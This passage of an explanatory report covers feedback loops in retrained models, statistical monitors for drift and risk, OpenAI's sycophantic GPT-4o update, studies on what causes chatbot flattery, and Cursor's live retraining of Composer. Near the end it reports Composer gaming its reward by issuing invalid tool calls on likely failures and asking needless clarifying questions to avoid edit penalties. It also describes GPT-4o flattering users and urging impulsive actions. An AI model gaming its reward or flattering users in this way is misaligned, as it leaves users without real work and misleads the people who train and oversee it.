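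The variation also has to be of the right kind. The signal that destabilised the simulated plant varied a lot, but too fast. The variation must be large as well. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* states that the system stays bounded if the excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. For some systems and disturbances, some signals let a setting drift without limit.

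With too little excitation, a system can also fail in bursts. The output stays on target while the settings slowly drift, until they reach values at which the controller starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing variation, so the settings improve and the output steadies. The drift can then begin again.

Other repairs changed the update rule. Engineers added a term that pulls the settings back, much like the penalty in regularized retraining, or confined them to a fixed range. Proofs for these versions generally show that the error stays bounded, not that it shrinks to zero. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, describe most of the earlier responses to Rohrs as qualitative or valid only near a particular operating point. They proved that confining the settings keeps a simple first-order plant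 bounded from any start and for any reference signal, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the one Rohrs used. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) still separates the "ideal case", with known delay, limited order and known sign, from the robust designs that practical use requires.

### How far the parallel holds for users

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares neglected dynamics with data that a trained model has never seen. For loops that run through people, the resemblance is close in one respect, since Åström's curve of equally good settings is a case of the flat-bottomed loss that the convergence theorem excludes. If an operator's data vary too little, perhaps because the model has settled and always promotes the same videos, the loss may be flat in some directions without the operator noticing.

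The settings of Rohrs's controller drifted because each update added to the previous ones. This failure is less likely on a platform that refits its model from scratch on new data, because its updates don't accumulate. Systems that apply a stream of small updates to the same parameters, as ByteDance's recommender does, are more like Rohrs's controller.

Engineers also knew roughly where their models were wrong. The responses left out of a machine's model are usually fast, so engineers could avoid exciting them by keeping the reference signal slow. With people, the responses left out may well be slow, such as forming a habit, losing trust or deciding to leave. The equivalent of Rohrs's signal might then be a policy that the platform keeps in place for months, and a quick experiment would end before the response appeared.

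Unlike a plant, people can also change in response to the testing itself. In the cursor game by Chasnov and colleagues, participants behaved differently depending on how fast the machine adapted to them. Persistent excitation of a plant wears it somewhat and uses energy, but with users it means experimenting on people for as long as the system runs. The precedent therefore gives good reason to distrust a proof whose conditions nobody has tested, but less reason to expect the engineers' remedies to work on users.

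### What a certificate can claim after an update

The experiments above could support a certificate of limited scope. It might state, with 95% confidence, that b was at most 0.8 for a platform's adult viewers in March, when predictions were near 4 minutes and responses were measured over one week. Retraining changes the model and may take it outside those limits. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the same difficulty in engineering. A plant model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change proposed by the adaptive algorithm may cause instability.

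*Distribution-Free Guarantees for Systems with Decision-Dependent Noise* (Zhang, Ratliff and Dong, 2024) shows what renewal after every update would involve. It considers a system whose random disturbances depend on how the operator controls it. The operator fixes a control plan, runs the system many times and records the size of the disturbances. A limit near the top of the recorded values covers the disturbances in a new run with a chosen probability, whatever their distribution. The operator then computes the plan that does best against the worst disturbance within that limit.

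Changing the plan changes the disturbances, so the operator has to collect new samples after each change. For a plan with ten steps and an overall confidence of 95%, each step needs a confidence of 99.5%, which takes at least 199 runs per update. The runs must also be independent and start from the same state, which a platform with one continuing population cannot easily arrange.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the cycle converges under certain conditions. One is again a sensitivity assumption, that the limit on the disturbances changes by at most a fixed amount per unit change in the plan. The guarantee for the current plan doesn't require this assumption, but any claim about the next plan does if it is made before the new samples arrive.

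With such an assumption, a certificate can remain valid after an update, though its margin shrinks. Suppose engineers assume that b changes by at most 0.05 for each minute that predictions move away from the tested value, and by at most 0.01 per week through outside drift. If the upper limit on b starts at 0.8, an update that moves predictions by 2 minutes raises it to 0.9. Even with no further updates, the limit then reaches 1 after ten more weeks and the certificate expires. Without the update, it would have lasted 20 weeks. Engineers can use the platform's own data to refute the figures of 0.05 and 0.01, but not to prove them.

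A certificate should end as soon as a change invalidates the measurement behind it. Such changes include a new cutoff for how the platform acts on predictions, a redesigned display and the arrival of a group of users the experiment did not cover. The certificate also does not cover habits that take longer to form than the experiment lasted.

Fast retraining makes it impractical to certify each version. If a company updates a coding assistant every five hours and an experiment takes a week, it will have released more than 30 versions before the result arrives. The company would instead have to certify a range of models in advance and block any update outside it. The journal version of the Rohrs paper reaches a similar position. The 1983 report concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence, but the 1985 version accepts them where engineers can guarantee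 stability another way, such as by switching to a backup controller known to be stable. For a retrained model, the nearest equivalent is an earlier version, but users may have changed since the operator last deployed it, so the backup needs testing too.

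## What can a monitor detect from inside the loop?

A certificate of stability stops being valid when users begin to respond differently, so the operator needs a monitor that checks outcomes as they arrive and detects the change. The monitor has to run for months without raising many false alarms, and ordinary statistical tests are badly suited to this. If an operator tests each day's data separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. An anytime-valid test avoids this problem because its stated false-alarm probability covers the whole period, however often the operator looks at the result.

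### Testing by betting

Suppose an operator requires a model to be wrong in at most 10% of cases. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each case, bets 20% of its current wealth, at odds of 9 to 1, that the model will make an error. An error multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and a correct output multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the monitor loses on average. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

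Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, limits the probability of a false alarm to 1/20, however long the monitor runs. Suppose the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 20. As long as the model meets the requirement, no bet is favourable, so the monitor's expected wealth never exceeds 1. Wealth is also never negative, so if it reached 20 with a probability above 1/20, those cases alone would push the expected wealth above 1, which is impossible.

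Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the wealth after t cases as

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)).

Here z is the loss in each case, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the highest acceptable average loss (not the sensitivity). λ sets the size of the bet and may depend on earlier outcomes but not on the next one. In the example, ε is 0.1 and λ is 2.

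The delay before an alarm depends mostly on how far the error rate exceeds the limit. At a true rate of 30%, wealth typically grows by 16.5% per case and reaches 20 after about 20 cases. At 12%, the same bet typically loses 7% per case and will probably never lead to an alarm, because wealth typically grows only when the rate is above about 18%. The best bet for a rate of 12% multiplies wealth by 1.2 after an error and by 0.978 otherwise, but still takes about 1,400 cases to reach 20. At 11%, the best bet takes about 5,500, so halving the excess roughly quadruples the delay.

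Nobody knows the true rate in advance, so the monitor can divide its initial wealth between several bets. If it puts half on the bet for large excesses and half on the bet for 12%, the successful half has to grow about 40-fold for the total to reach 20. This takes about 24 cases at a rate of 30% and 1,750 at a rate of 12%, and covering both adds only a modest delay.

A long period without problems can slow detection much more. If the model is wrong in exactly 10% of the first 1,000 cases, a monitor that keeps betting with λ = 2 loses almost all its wealth. If the error rate then rises to 30%, the monitor needs about 660 cases to raise an alarm instead of 20. Timans and colleagues derive the general result that the worst-case delay grows with the time before the change. Their monitor reduces this problem by betting nothing while the observed average loss is below the limit.

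Another remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, is to start a new bet with fresh wealth at every step and raise an alarm when the bets' total wealth reaches some threshold c. It detects late changes faster, but its guarantee is weaker. False alarms will eventually happen, though the average time until one is at least c steps.

### Monitors for deployed models

Timans and colleagues tested their betting monitor with 10% limits on both the error rate and false alarms. In one experiment, an image classifier trained on animals and vehicles had to recognise outliers while the share of house-number photographs increased step by step. In another, a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images received images from the following five years. In a third, a model predicted the wear of a ship's gas turbine as it deteriorated. The betting monitor was the fastest of the methods with a false-alarm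 guarantee on the satellite images, and it offered a good compromise between speed and false alarms on the outliers. Tracking the average error so far gave earlier warnings in these two experiments, but too many were false.

This monitor needs the correct answer for every case before it places the next bet. It doesn't require cases to be independent or their distribution to stay the same. The guarantee applies to one decision threshold over time. Timans and colleagues monitored many candidate thresholds at once, but an operator who keeps switching to whichever currently looks safest doesn't get the same guarantee.

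Correct answers are often expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label most of the data. They calculate the average loss according to those labels, then correct it with a few cases for which they also have the true label:

estimated loss = loss by model labels + (true loss − loss by model labels, on the cases with true labels).

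The correction removes the labelling model's bias however inaccurate that model is, although an inaccurate one makes the estimate noisier. In one test, a deteriorating image classifier crossed the limit at step 600. A monitor with one true label and 15 model labels per step detected this at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A language model answering questions crossed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. The extra labels therefore shortened the delay by 12% to 20%, which is useful, but they don't replace true labels. With GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, the alarm for the language model came earlier, at about step 450.

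Zhang and colleagues allow the distribution to change in any way over time but assume that data points are independent. That assumption is doubtful in a closed loop, where one viewer's behaviour affects what the next viewer sees. Their monitor also tests the average loss since deployment, which hides recent problems. If a model is wrong in 10% of its first 1,000 cases and in 30% after that, the average takes about another 111 cases to exceed 12%, and allowing for statistical uncertainty would make the delay longer.

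A different kind of monitor looks for any change in the data. A conformal test scores each new case by how unusual it is, often using the size of the model's error, and ranks that score among earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets that some ranks will come up more often than others, and its running wealth from these bets is called a conformal test martingale.

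Many changes are harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital tool that predicts sepsis. A shift towards younger patients needn't cause problems, because sepsis is less common and easier to predict among them, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would. Its method reweights the earlier scores to allow for a change in the mix of patients, so it raises an alarm only if that change is too extreme to adjust for or if the relation between patients' features and their outcomes has changed. A second test that uses only the features helps distinguish these two cases. Neither test can show whether the deployed model caused the change.

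In three experiments, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases. Monitors that tracked how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true value took 537, 603 and 803. All of them had the same 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. WATCH's advantage was much smaller when both kinds of monitor only had to limit how often false alarms occurred, and it disappeared on the bicycle data.

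WATCH also needs a label for each case, and its guarantee requires a condition that its first versions omitted. New data may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding a counterexample with only three observations. Retraining on the latest round violates it. On the video platform, the retrained model makes a different prediction if viewers watched for 2 minutes and then 3 than if they watched for 3 minutes and then 2.

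For chatbots, there may be no correct answer to compare with. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) instead measures how much each message helps to predict the reply, which requires no labels. Replacing a message with one from another turn of the same conversation reduced this measure by 87% to 92%. However, all 58 of the paper's conversations between a person and a chatbot came from one author. The paper doesn't test how quickly the measure detects a problem or how often it raises false alarms, and doesn't present it as a working detector.

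### When the model and its monitor learn from the same errors

In most of these experiments, the monitored model didn't change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model learns from the same errors that its monitor tests. The experiments used three existing forecasting models, kept frozen, on five public data series covering electricity transformers, weather, power use and road traffic. Each model forecast the next 96 time steps. A small adapter corrected the forecasts by learning from past errors, and a conformal test monitored the adapter's errors with an alarm threshold of 20. After an alarm, the adapter learned faster for 50 steps.

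This loop has no users, and its forecasts don't affect the weather, so any problem comes from how the adapter, the monitor and the data interact. A loop with users could have these problems and others.

The monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data. The researchers had modified the standard test by limiting its memory and resetting its wealth after each alarm, so they also applied the textbook version to 180 saved runs. It crossed the threshold in all 180. If the data had been exchangeable, the expected number of runs crossing it would have been at most 9.

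One cause was the reuse of labels. Two 96-step forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values. A single unusual value therefore affects 96 consecutive scores, and the monitor counts each one as new evidence. Han and colleagues proved that the scores are then not exchangeable, even if the model is perfect and nothing changes. The correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96.

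One simulation tested this effect with known true forecasts and only random noise added. The textbook test crossed the threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on how it broke ties, when every label had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when consecutive labels shared their noise. With a learning adapter, the number rose from 1 or 2 to 54 or 55. Keeping only every 96th score restores the guarantee if the scores come from the true forecasts. With a learning adapter, this reduces the alarms but provides no guarantee, and it leaves the monitor with far fewer scores.

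Operators can easily create the same overlap. If a platform calculates a 30-day average of watch time every morning, each average shares 29 of its 30 days with the previous one. A monitor that treats these averages as independent observations will count the same unusual day 30 times.

The adapter's own learning also caused false alarms. In a simulation with no drift, the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs. The scores rose as the adapter improved its estimate of how noisy the data were, and the monitor flagged that rise as a change in the data. Variants with a fixed noise estimate raised alarms in only 1 to 3 of 60 runs, and a longer warm-up period eliminated the alarms.

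These remedies didn't solve the problem on real data. With the noise estimate fixed, the monitor still raised alarms in all 45 runs. The errors of the frozen models, which did no learning, also crossed the threshold in all 45 runs. Real data series have their own patterns that violate exchangeability, so an operator cannot blame the adapter for every false alarm.

### Automatic responses can make things worse

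A monitor may do harm if its alarms trigger changes automatically. In one test, the adapter received the true values for all 96 future steps immediately after each forecast. This is impossible in practice, but researchers often evaluate forecasting systems this way. Without the monitor, the adapter completed all 450 runs, including some with deliberately corrupted labels. With the monitor and its automatic response, 60 runs diverged, meaning their average error was more than 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast.

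Han and colleagues traced much of the damage to one part of the response to an alarm, which reduced the weight the adapter gave its existing estimates. The adapter then adjusted too much when a brief disturbance hit the weather data. Removing this part of the response reduced diverging runs from 60 to 1.

When the adapter had to wait for the true values, as it would in practice, only 2 runs diverged with the full response and 1 without it. On uncorrupted weather data, the response increased the error in all 60 paired runs, in one case from an average of 0.52 to 1.63. These runs used the same weather record and differed only in their random settings, so they are weaker evidence than 60 separate records would be.

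Under two realistic ways of revealing the true values, the adapter had a higher error than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. The median increase was 34% under one and 60% under the other. When the test revealed the true values immediately, which is impossible in practice, the adapter beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 comparisons. An operator who relied on such a test would have deployed an adapter that made the forecasts worse. Another published method improved the forecasts on all four data series other than weather, so these results don't show that adaptation fails in general.

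A gentler response is to combine the frozen and adapted forecasts and give more weight to whichever has had smaller errors. With delayed feedback and uncorrupted data, the combination's error was typically within 0.3% of the frozen model's, and at worst 17.7% above it. However, when Han and colleagues shifted the labels by a constant amount, the combination followed the corrupted labels, because its weights depended on errors measured against them.

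### What a frozen reference still shows

Adaptation can also hide a real change from the monitor. When a rival service lowers the video platform's stable signal from 2 minutes to 1 and b is 0.5, the adapting model's predictions are too high by 1 minute in the next round, then by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The error nearly disappears within a few rounds, although the rival is still there. If a frozen model keeps predicting the old level of 4 minutes for its own group of viewers, its predictions stay 1 minute too high for as long as the rival remains.

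Han and colleagues found this effect when they added a lasting change to their data. A detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 matching runs without the change. The same detector raised no alarm on the adapter's errors in any of the 45 runs. The adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps, while the frozen model's error scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level 2,000 steps later.

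Over a longer period, a live version that tested every 96th score detected the change in 43 of 45 runs, typically after 400 to 500 steps. It also raised alarms in 8 of the 45 runs without the change. Dependence in the data invalidated this detector's formal guarantee too, so a frozen reference provides a clearer signal but doesn't restore the guarantee.

A frozen model's errors depend on whether users see its predictions. An operator can run a frozen model in the background and compare its predictions with the behaviour of people who use the adapting one, but its errors then include changes that the adapting model has caused. Suppose s is 2, b is 1.1 and the platform freezes a copy that predicts 4 minutes. Watch time under the adapting model rises to 6.4, 9.04 and 11.94 minutes, so the background copy's error grows from 2.4 to 5.04 and then 7.94 minutes. A separate group of viewers who receive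 the frozen predictions watch for 6.4 minutes every round, so the error for them stays at 2.4. The background copy therefore detects both self-caused and outside shift, but only the separate group helps to distinguish them, provided that the rest of the platform doesn't influence it.

A frozen model also becomes outdated. After a permanent but harmless change, its errors stay high, and the operator eventually has to freeze a newer copy. If the adapting model has already adjusted to a harmful change by then, the new copy will treat the harmful state as normal. Keeping several copies of different ages reduces this risk, but if each copy serves its own group of users, adding copies makes the groups smaller.

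### Why a test of conditional risk can survive feedback

The monitor by Timans and colleagues tests conditional risk, the expected loss in the next case given everything that has happened so far. In a loop, earlier outputs influence the next user, but conditional risk already takes those outputs into account. If it is at most 10%, the next bet is at best fair, whatever led up to it, so Ville's inequality still applies. The test also remains valid after retraining, because the requirement applies to whichever model is in use, and the monitor can carry its wealth from one version to the next.

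An exchangeability test relies on a stronger assumption, that every order of the data is equally likely. Even a stable loop violates this. With b = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, watch time is 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875 minutes in the first five rounds. If these values were exchangeable, the chance of seeing them in rising order would be 1 in 120. A test would count this as evidence of a change, although the loop is settling in line with the convergence theorem.

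Lu (2026) explains in *One Probability, Two Roles* that if each forecast equals the conditional expectation of the outcome given the past, the average forecast error converges to zero, but the average outcome may never settle. This convergence doesn't require the data to be independent, exchangeable or drawn from an unchanging distribution. Suppose watch time is 2 minutes for one round, 4 for the next two, 2 for the next four, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. A model can forecast this pattern without error, yet the average watch time keeps swinging between about 2.7 and 3.3 minutes. Conditional risk can therefore be low even when the loop is unstable in the sense that its long-run averages don't settle.

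Overlapping outcomes are a problem for this test too. Suppose a platform requires that at most 10% of viewers report dissatisfaction, and each day it tests the share over the past 30 days. After a very bad week, the next day's figure is almost certain to exceed 10%, so the conditional risk is above the limit. The monitor may then keep gaining wealth because of that one week. A resulting alarm would be correct by the test's definition, but viewers may no longer be dissatisfied. Testing each day's new reports separately avoids the problem.

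Delayed outcomes are harder to monitor. A lender that waits a year for repayment data can run a valid test on each result as it arrives, but any alarm is about loans made a year earlier. For a coding assistant that changes every five hours, even a week's delay means that the alarm is about a version the company has long since replaced.

The test also covers only people whose outcomes the operator observes. When non-native speakers stop using a speech assistant because it fails them, its measured error rate may fall, and the monitor's wealth would then fall because they left.

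### Failures that cause few errors

Most of these monitors test whether predictions are accurate, but a loop can fail while its predictions remain accurate. If b is 1.05, watch time eventually doubles about every 14 rounds. Each prediction is based on the previous round, so it is always too low, but the error approaches only 4.8% of actual watch time. A monitor that allows an average error of 10% would not raise an alarm, however long the growth continued. The operator would have to check watch time itself against limits set in advance, and compare it with the frozen group to see whether the growth comes from the loop.

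Abrupt responses can be very easy or almost impossible to detect from errors. In the school example with a cutoff for extra help, every prediction is wrong once the loop alternates between 0 and 1. Three errors in a row would raise a new monitor's wealth to 22, enough for an alarm. On the platform that promotes videos with predictions above 3 minutes, the settled predictions of 1 and 5 minutes are both correct, so there are no errors to detect. An error monitor also cannot detect a cutoff that no deployed model has crossed.

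The same platform can divide its viewers into heavy and light users without changing total watch time or making any prediction errors. To detect this, it could randomly assign different first predictions to a small group of similar viewers and test whether their watch times still differ later. One early difference isn't enough to show a lasting division, because the effect of the first prediction may be fading slowly, as it does when the platform occasionally makes random exceptions to its cutoff.

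An operator cannot detect from a proxy alone, however much data it collects, that the proxy has stopped reflecting what users need. In Meta's live test of a chatbot trained on Love reactions, a monitor that counted those reactions would have recorded an improvement while the helpfulness score fell. The operator needs a separate measure, such as expert ratings, which are usually scarce. With 10 ratings a day, an operator would take about two days to detect a rise in the share of unhelpful answers from 10% to 30%, but more than four months to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. Using a model to label additional answers would shorten this only somewhat.

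An operator who runs several monitors also has to divide the false-alarm allowance between them. The combined false-alarm probability of five monitors, each with a threshold of 20, can reach 25%. Raising each threshold to 100 lowers that limit to 5%. In the betting example, the higher threshold increases the delay from about 20 cases to about 30 at an error rate of 30%, and from about 1,400 to about 2,200 at a rate of 12%.

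| Violation | Signal that would show it | Likely delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | Outcomes under the adapting model keep moving away from those of a group on a frozen model | Several rounds of retraining, or dozens if b is just above 1 | Prediction errors may stay small; influence between the groups hides the difference |
| Abrupt response | Behaviour jumps after a small change in the model | One round after a model crosses the cutoff | Cutoffs that no deployed model has crossed |
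| Outside drift | A frozen model's errors rise, including among users who receive its outputs | About 20 cases for a rise from 10% to 30%, or 1,400 for a rise to 12%, plus the wait for labels | The adapting model's own errors fade as it learns; a change in b can look the same |
| Diverging users | Similar users who randomly received different first predictions still differ later | Dozens of rounds if the effect of the start fades slowly | Totals and average errors; users who have left |
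| A proxy parting from welfare | A separate measure, such as expert ratings, falls while the proxy rises | Days for a large decline and months for a small one, at 10 ratings a day | Anything the separate measure also misses; the proxy alone shows nothing |

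## What has monitoring caught and missed in deployed systems?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Most tests before release had given good results because they measured what users liked, and no test measured flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

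OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

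Before releasing the update, OpenAI put the model through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by experienced staff and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared the results. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

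The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

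OpenAI's release process did not include a measure of sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none had yet become part of that process. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because the update had trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, good ratings were weak evidence that its answers had improved. The testers' impressions, a separate source of evidence, turned out to be a better guide.

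In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems even if A/B tests looked good.

This was one update in a loop, and nobody measured a divergence. Neither statement gives a figure for how much sycophancy rose, and the account describes no further training on reactions to the new version before OpenAI restored the old one. As in the watch-time example, one round cannot show whether sycophancy would have kept growing or levelled off.

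### What makes chatbots flatter?

If users' ratings cause flattery, each round of training on them could make it worse. If flattery comes mainly from other stages of training, removing the ratings would leave most of it in place. Three papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about the cause, partly because they measure different things.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(κr), where r is its reward and κ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a user states a false belief and the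 original model agrees with it in a share p of its answers, the new share is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(κr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1. After one training step, a model that agreed 20% of the time agrees 27% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time agrees 1.5% of the time. One step therefore has little effect on how often a model agrees with beliefs it already corrects reliably. Repeating the step can have a larger effect. If all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers have the same lower reward, four steps, each starting from the latest model, raise the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 56%.

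The people who compare answers can introduce the bias toward agreement, but a majority preference for agreeing answers does not guarantee that training will increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when training is weak and the reward model fits raters' choices exactly, agreement rises if the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one are positive. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. They choose agreement about 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so training would slightly reduce agreement.

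The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. On the prompts where it increased sycophancy, choosing from more answers increased it further. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

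Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because they may hold the mistaken belief that the answer should correct. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs ratings in a live product are particularly risky feedback, since the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

#### Evidence for other causes

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings. The researchers, mostly at Meta, used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF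 data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

The collections behind these averages differed widely. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. An operator's choice of raters may therefore matter more than whether it uses human ratings.

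Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, locate the main cause earlier in training. They tested three small families of open models whose developers had published versions from each stage. The stages include pre-training on large amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. One of their three benchmarks measures how often a model adopts an opinion that the user has stated, with 50% as the neutral score:

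| Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The other benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the fine-tuned version's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in shared opinions came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

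These results don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Other language models wrote a large share of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had themselves undergone preference training. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were on average closer to the models' internal representation of sycophancy than the rejected answers were. Their mixed results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that reward training increases agreement on some prompts and reduces it on others. The open models also didn't go through repeated rounds of training on their own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we can learn little from them about what such a loop would do.

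Feedback from automated judges can have a similar effect to human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, which they had chosen as likely to favour sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model using instructions that emphasised the value and another using instructions that emphasised its opposite. The average gap in inappropriate agreement between the two copies grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasising some increased inappropriate agreement and emphasising others reduced it.

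#### A loop through memory

Personalization had the largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in models ready for use. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with and without information about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. When a long technical conversation separated the user's profile from the message, the total increase was 2.42 points.

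Conversations that revealed personal information also raised agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from someone other than the test user. A long conversation about science and programming slightly reduced agreement. The users were synthetic, and each model answered a single message after a fixed context, so these figures measure how sensitive models are to personal information, not how often real users receive flattery.

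Personalization could create a closed loop even if the developer never retrains the model. An assistant stores what a user has said, which makes it more likely to agree with the user. Its agreement influences what the user says next, and the assistant stores that too. The experiment tested only one step of this loop. An operator who wanted a frozen reference for the loop would have to freeze the stored profile as well as the model. Tests without a profile could underestimate sycophancy. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

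### Coding models retrained on live use

The company Cursor retrains Composer, its assistant for writing and editing code, in cycles of about five hours, which is much faster than OpenAI's releases. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the company's description of this live retraining to March 2026. According to Jackson and colleagues, who work at Cursor, each cycle collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's parameters. Engineers then test whether the new version has become significantly worse, and release it if the results are good.

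Cursor releases new versions quickly so that each one learns almost entirely from reactions to itself. Training on reactions to an older version would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. But fast cycles also leave less time to notice a problem that emerges slowly. OpenAI took about two days after its rollout to recognise the sycophancy, and Cursor could release nine more versions in that time.

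Cursor reports that in an A/B test of its own product, Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. It gives no sample sizes, margins of error or test duration.

#### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned to exploit gaps in the reward at least twice. In one case, the exploit involved tool calls, which Composer must issue in a set format to read files or run commands. The engineers originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. The engineers solved this by counting invalid calls as failures. They don't explain in their account how they noticed the problem.

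Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking the user for clarification instead of writing code. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile for the model to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and they changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. They write that it would otherwise have fallen steeply.

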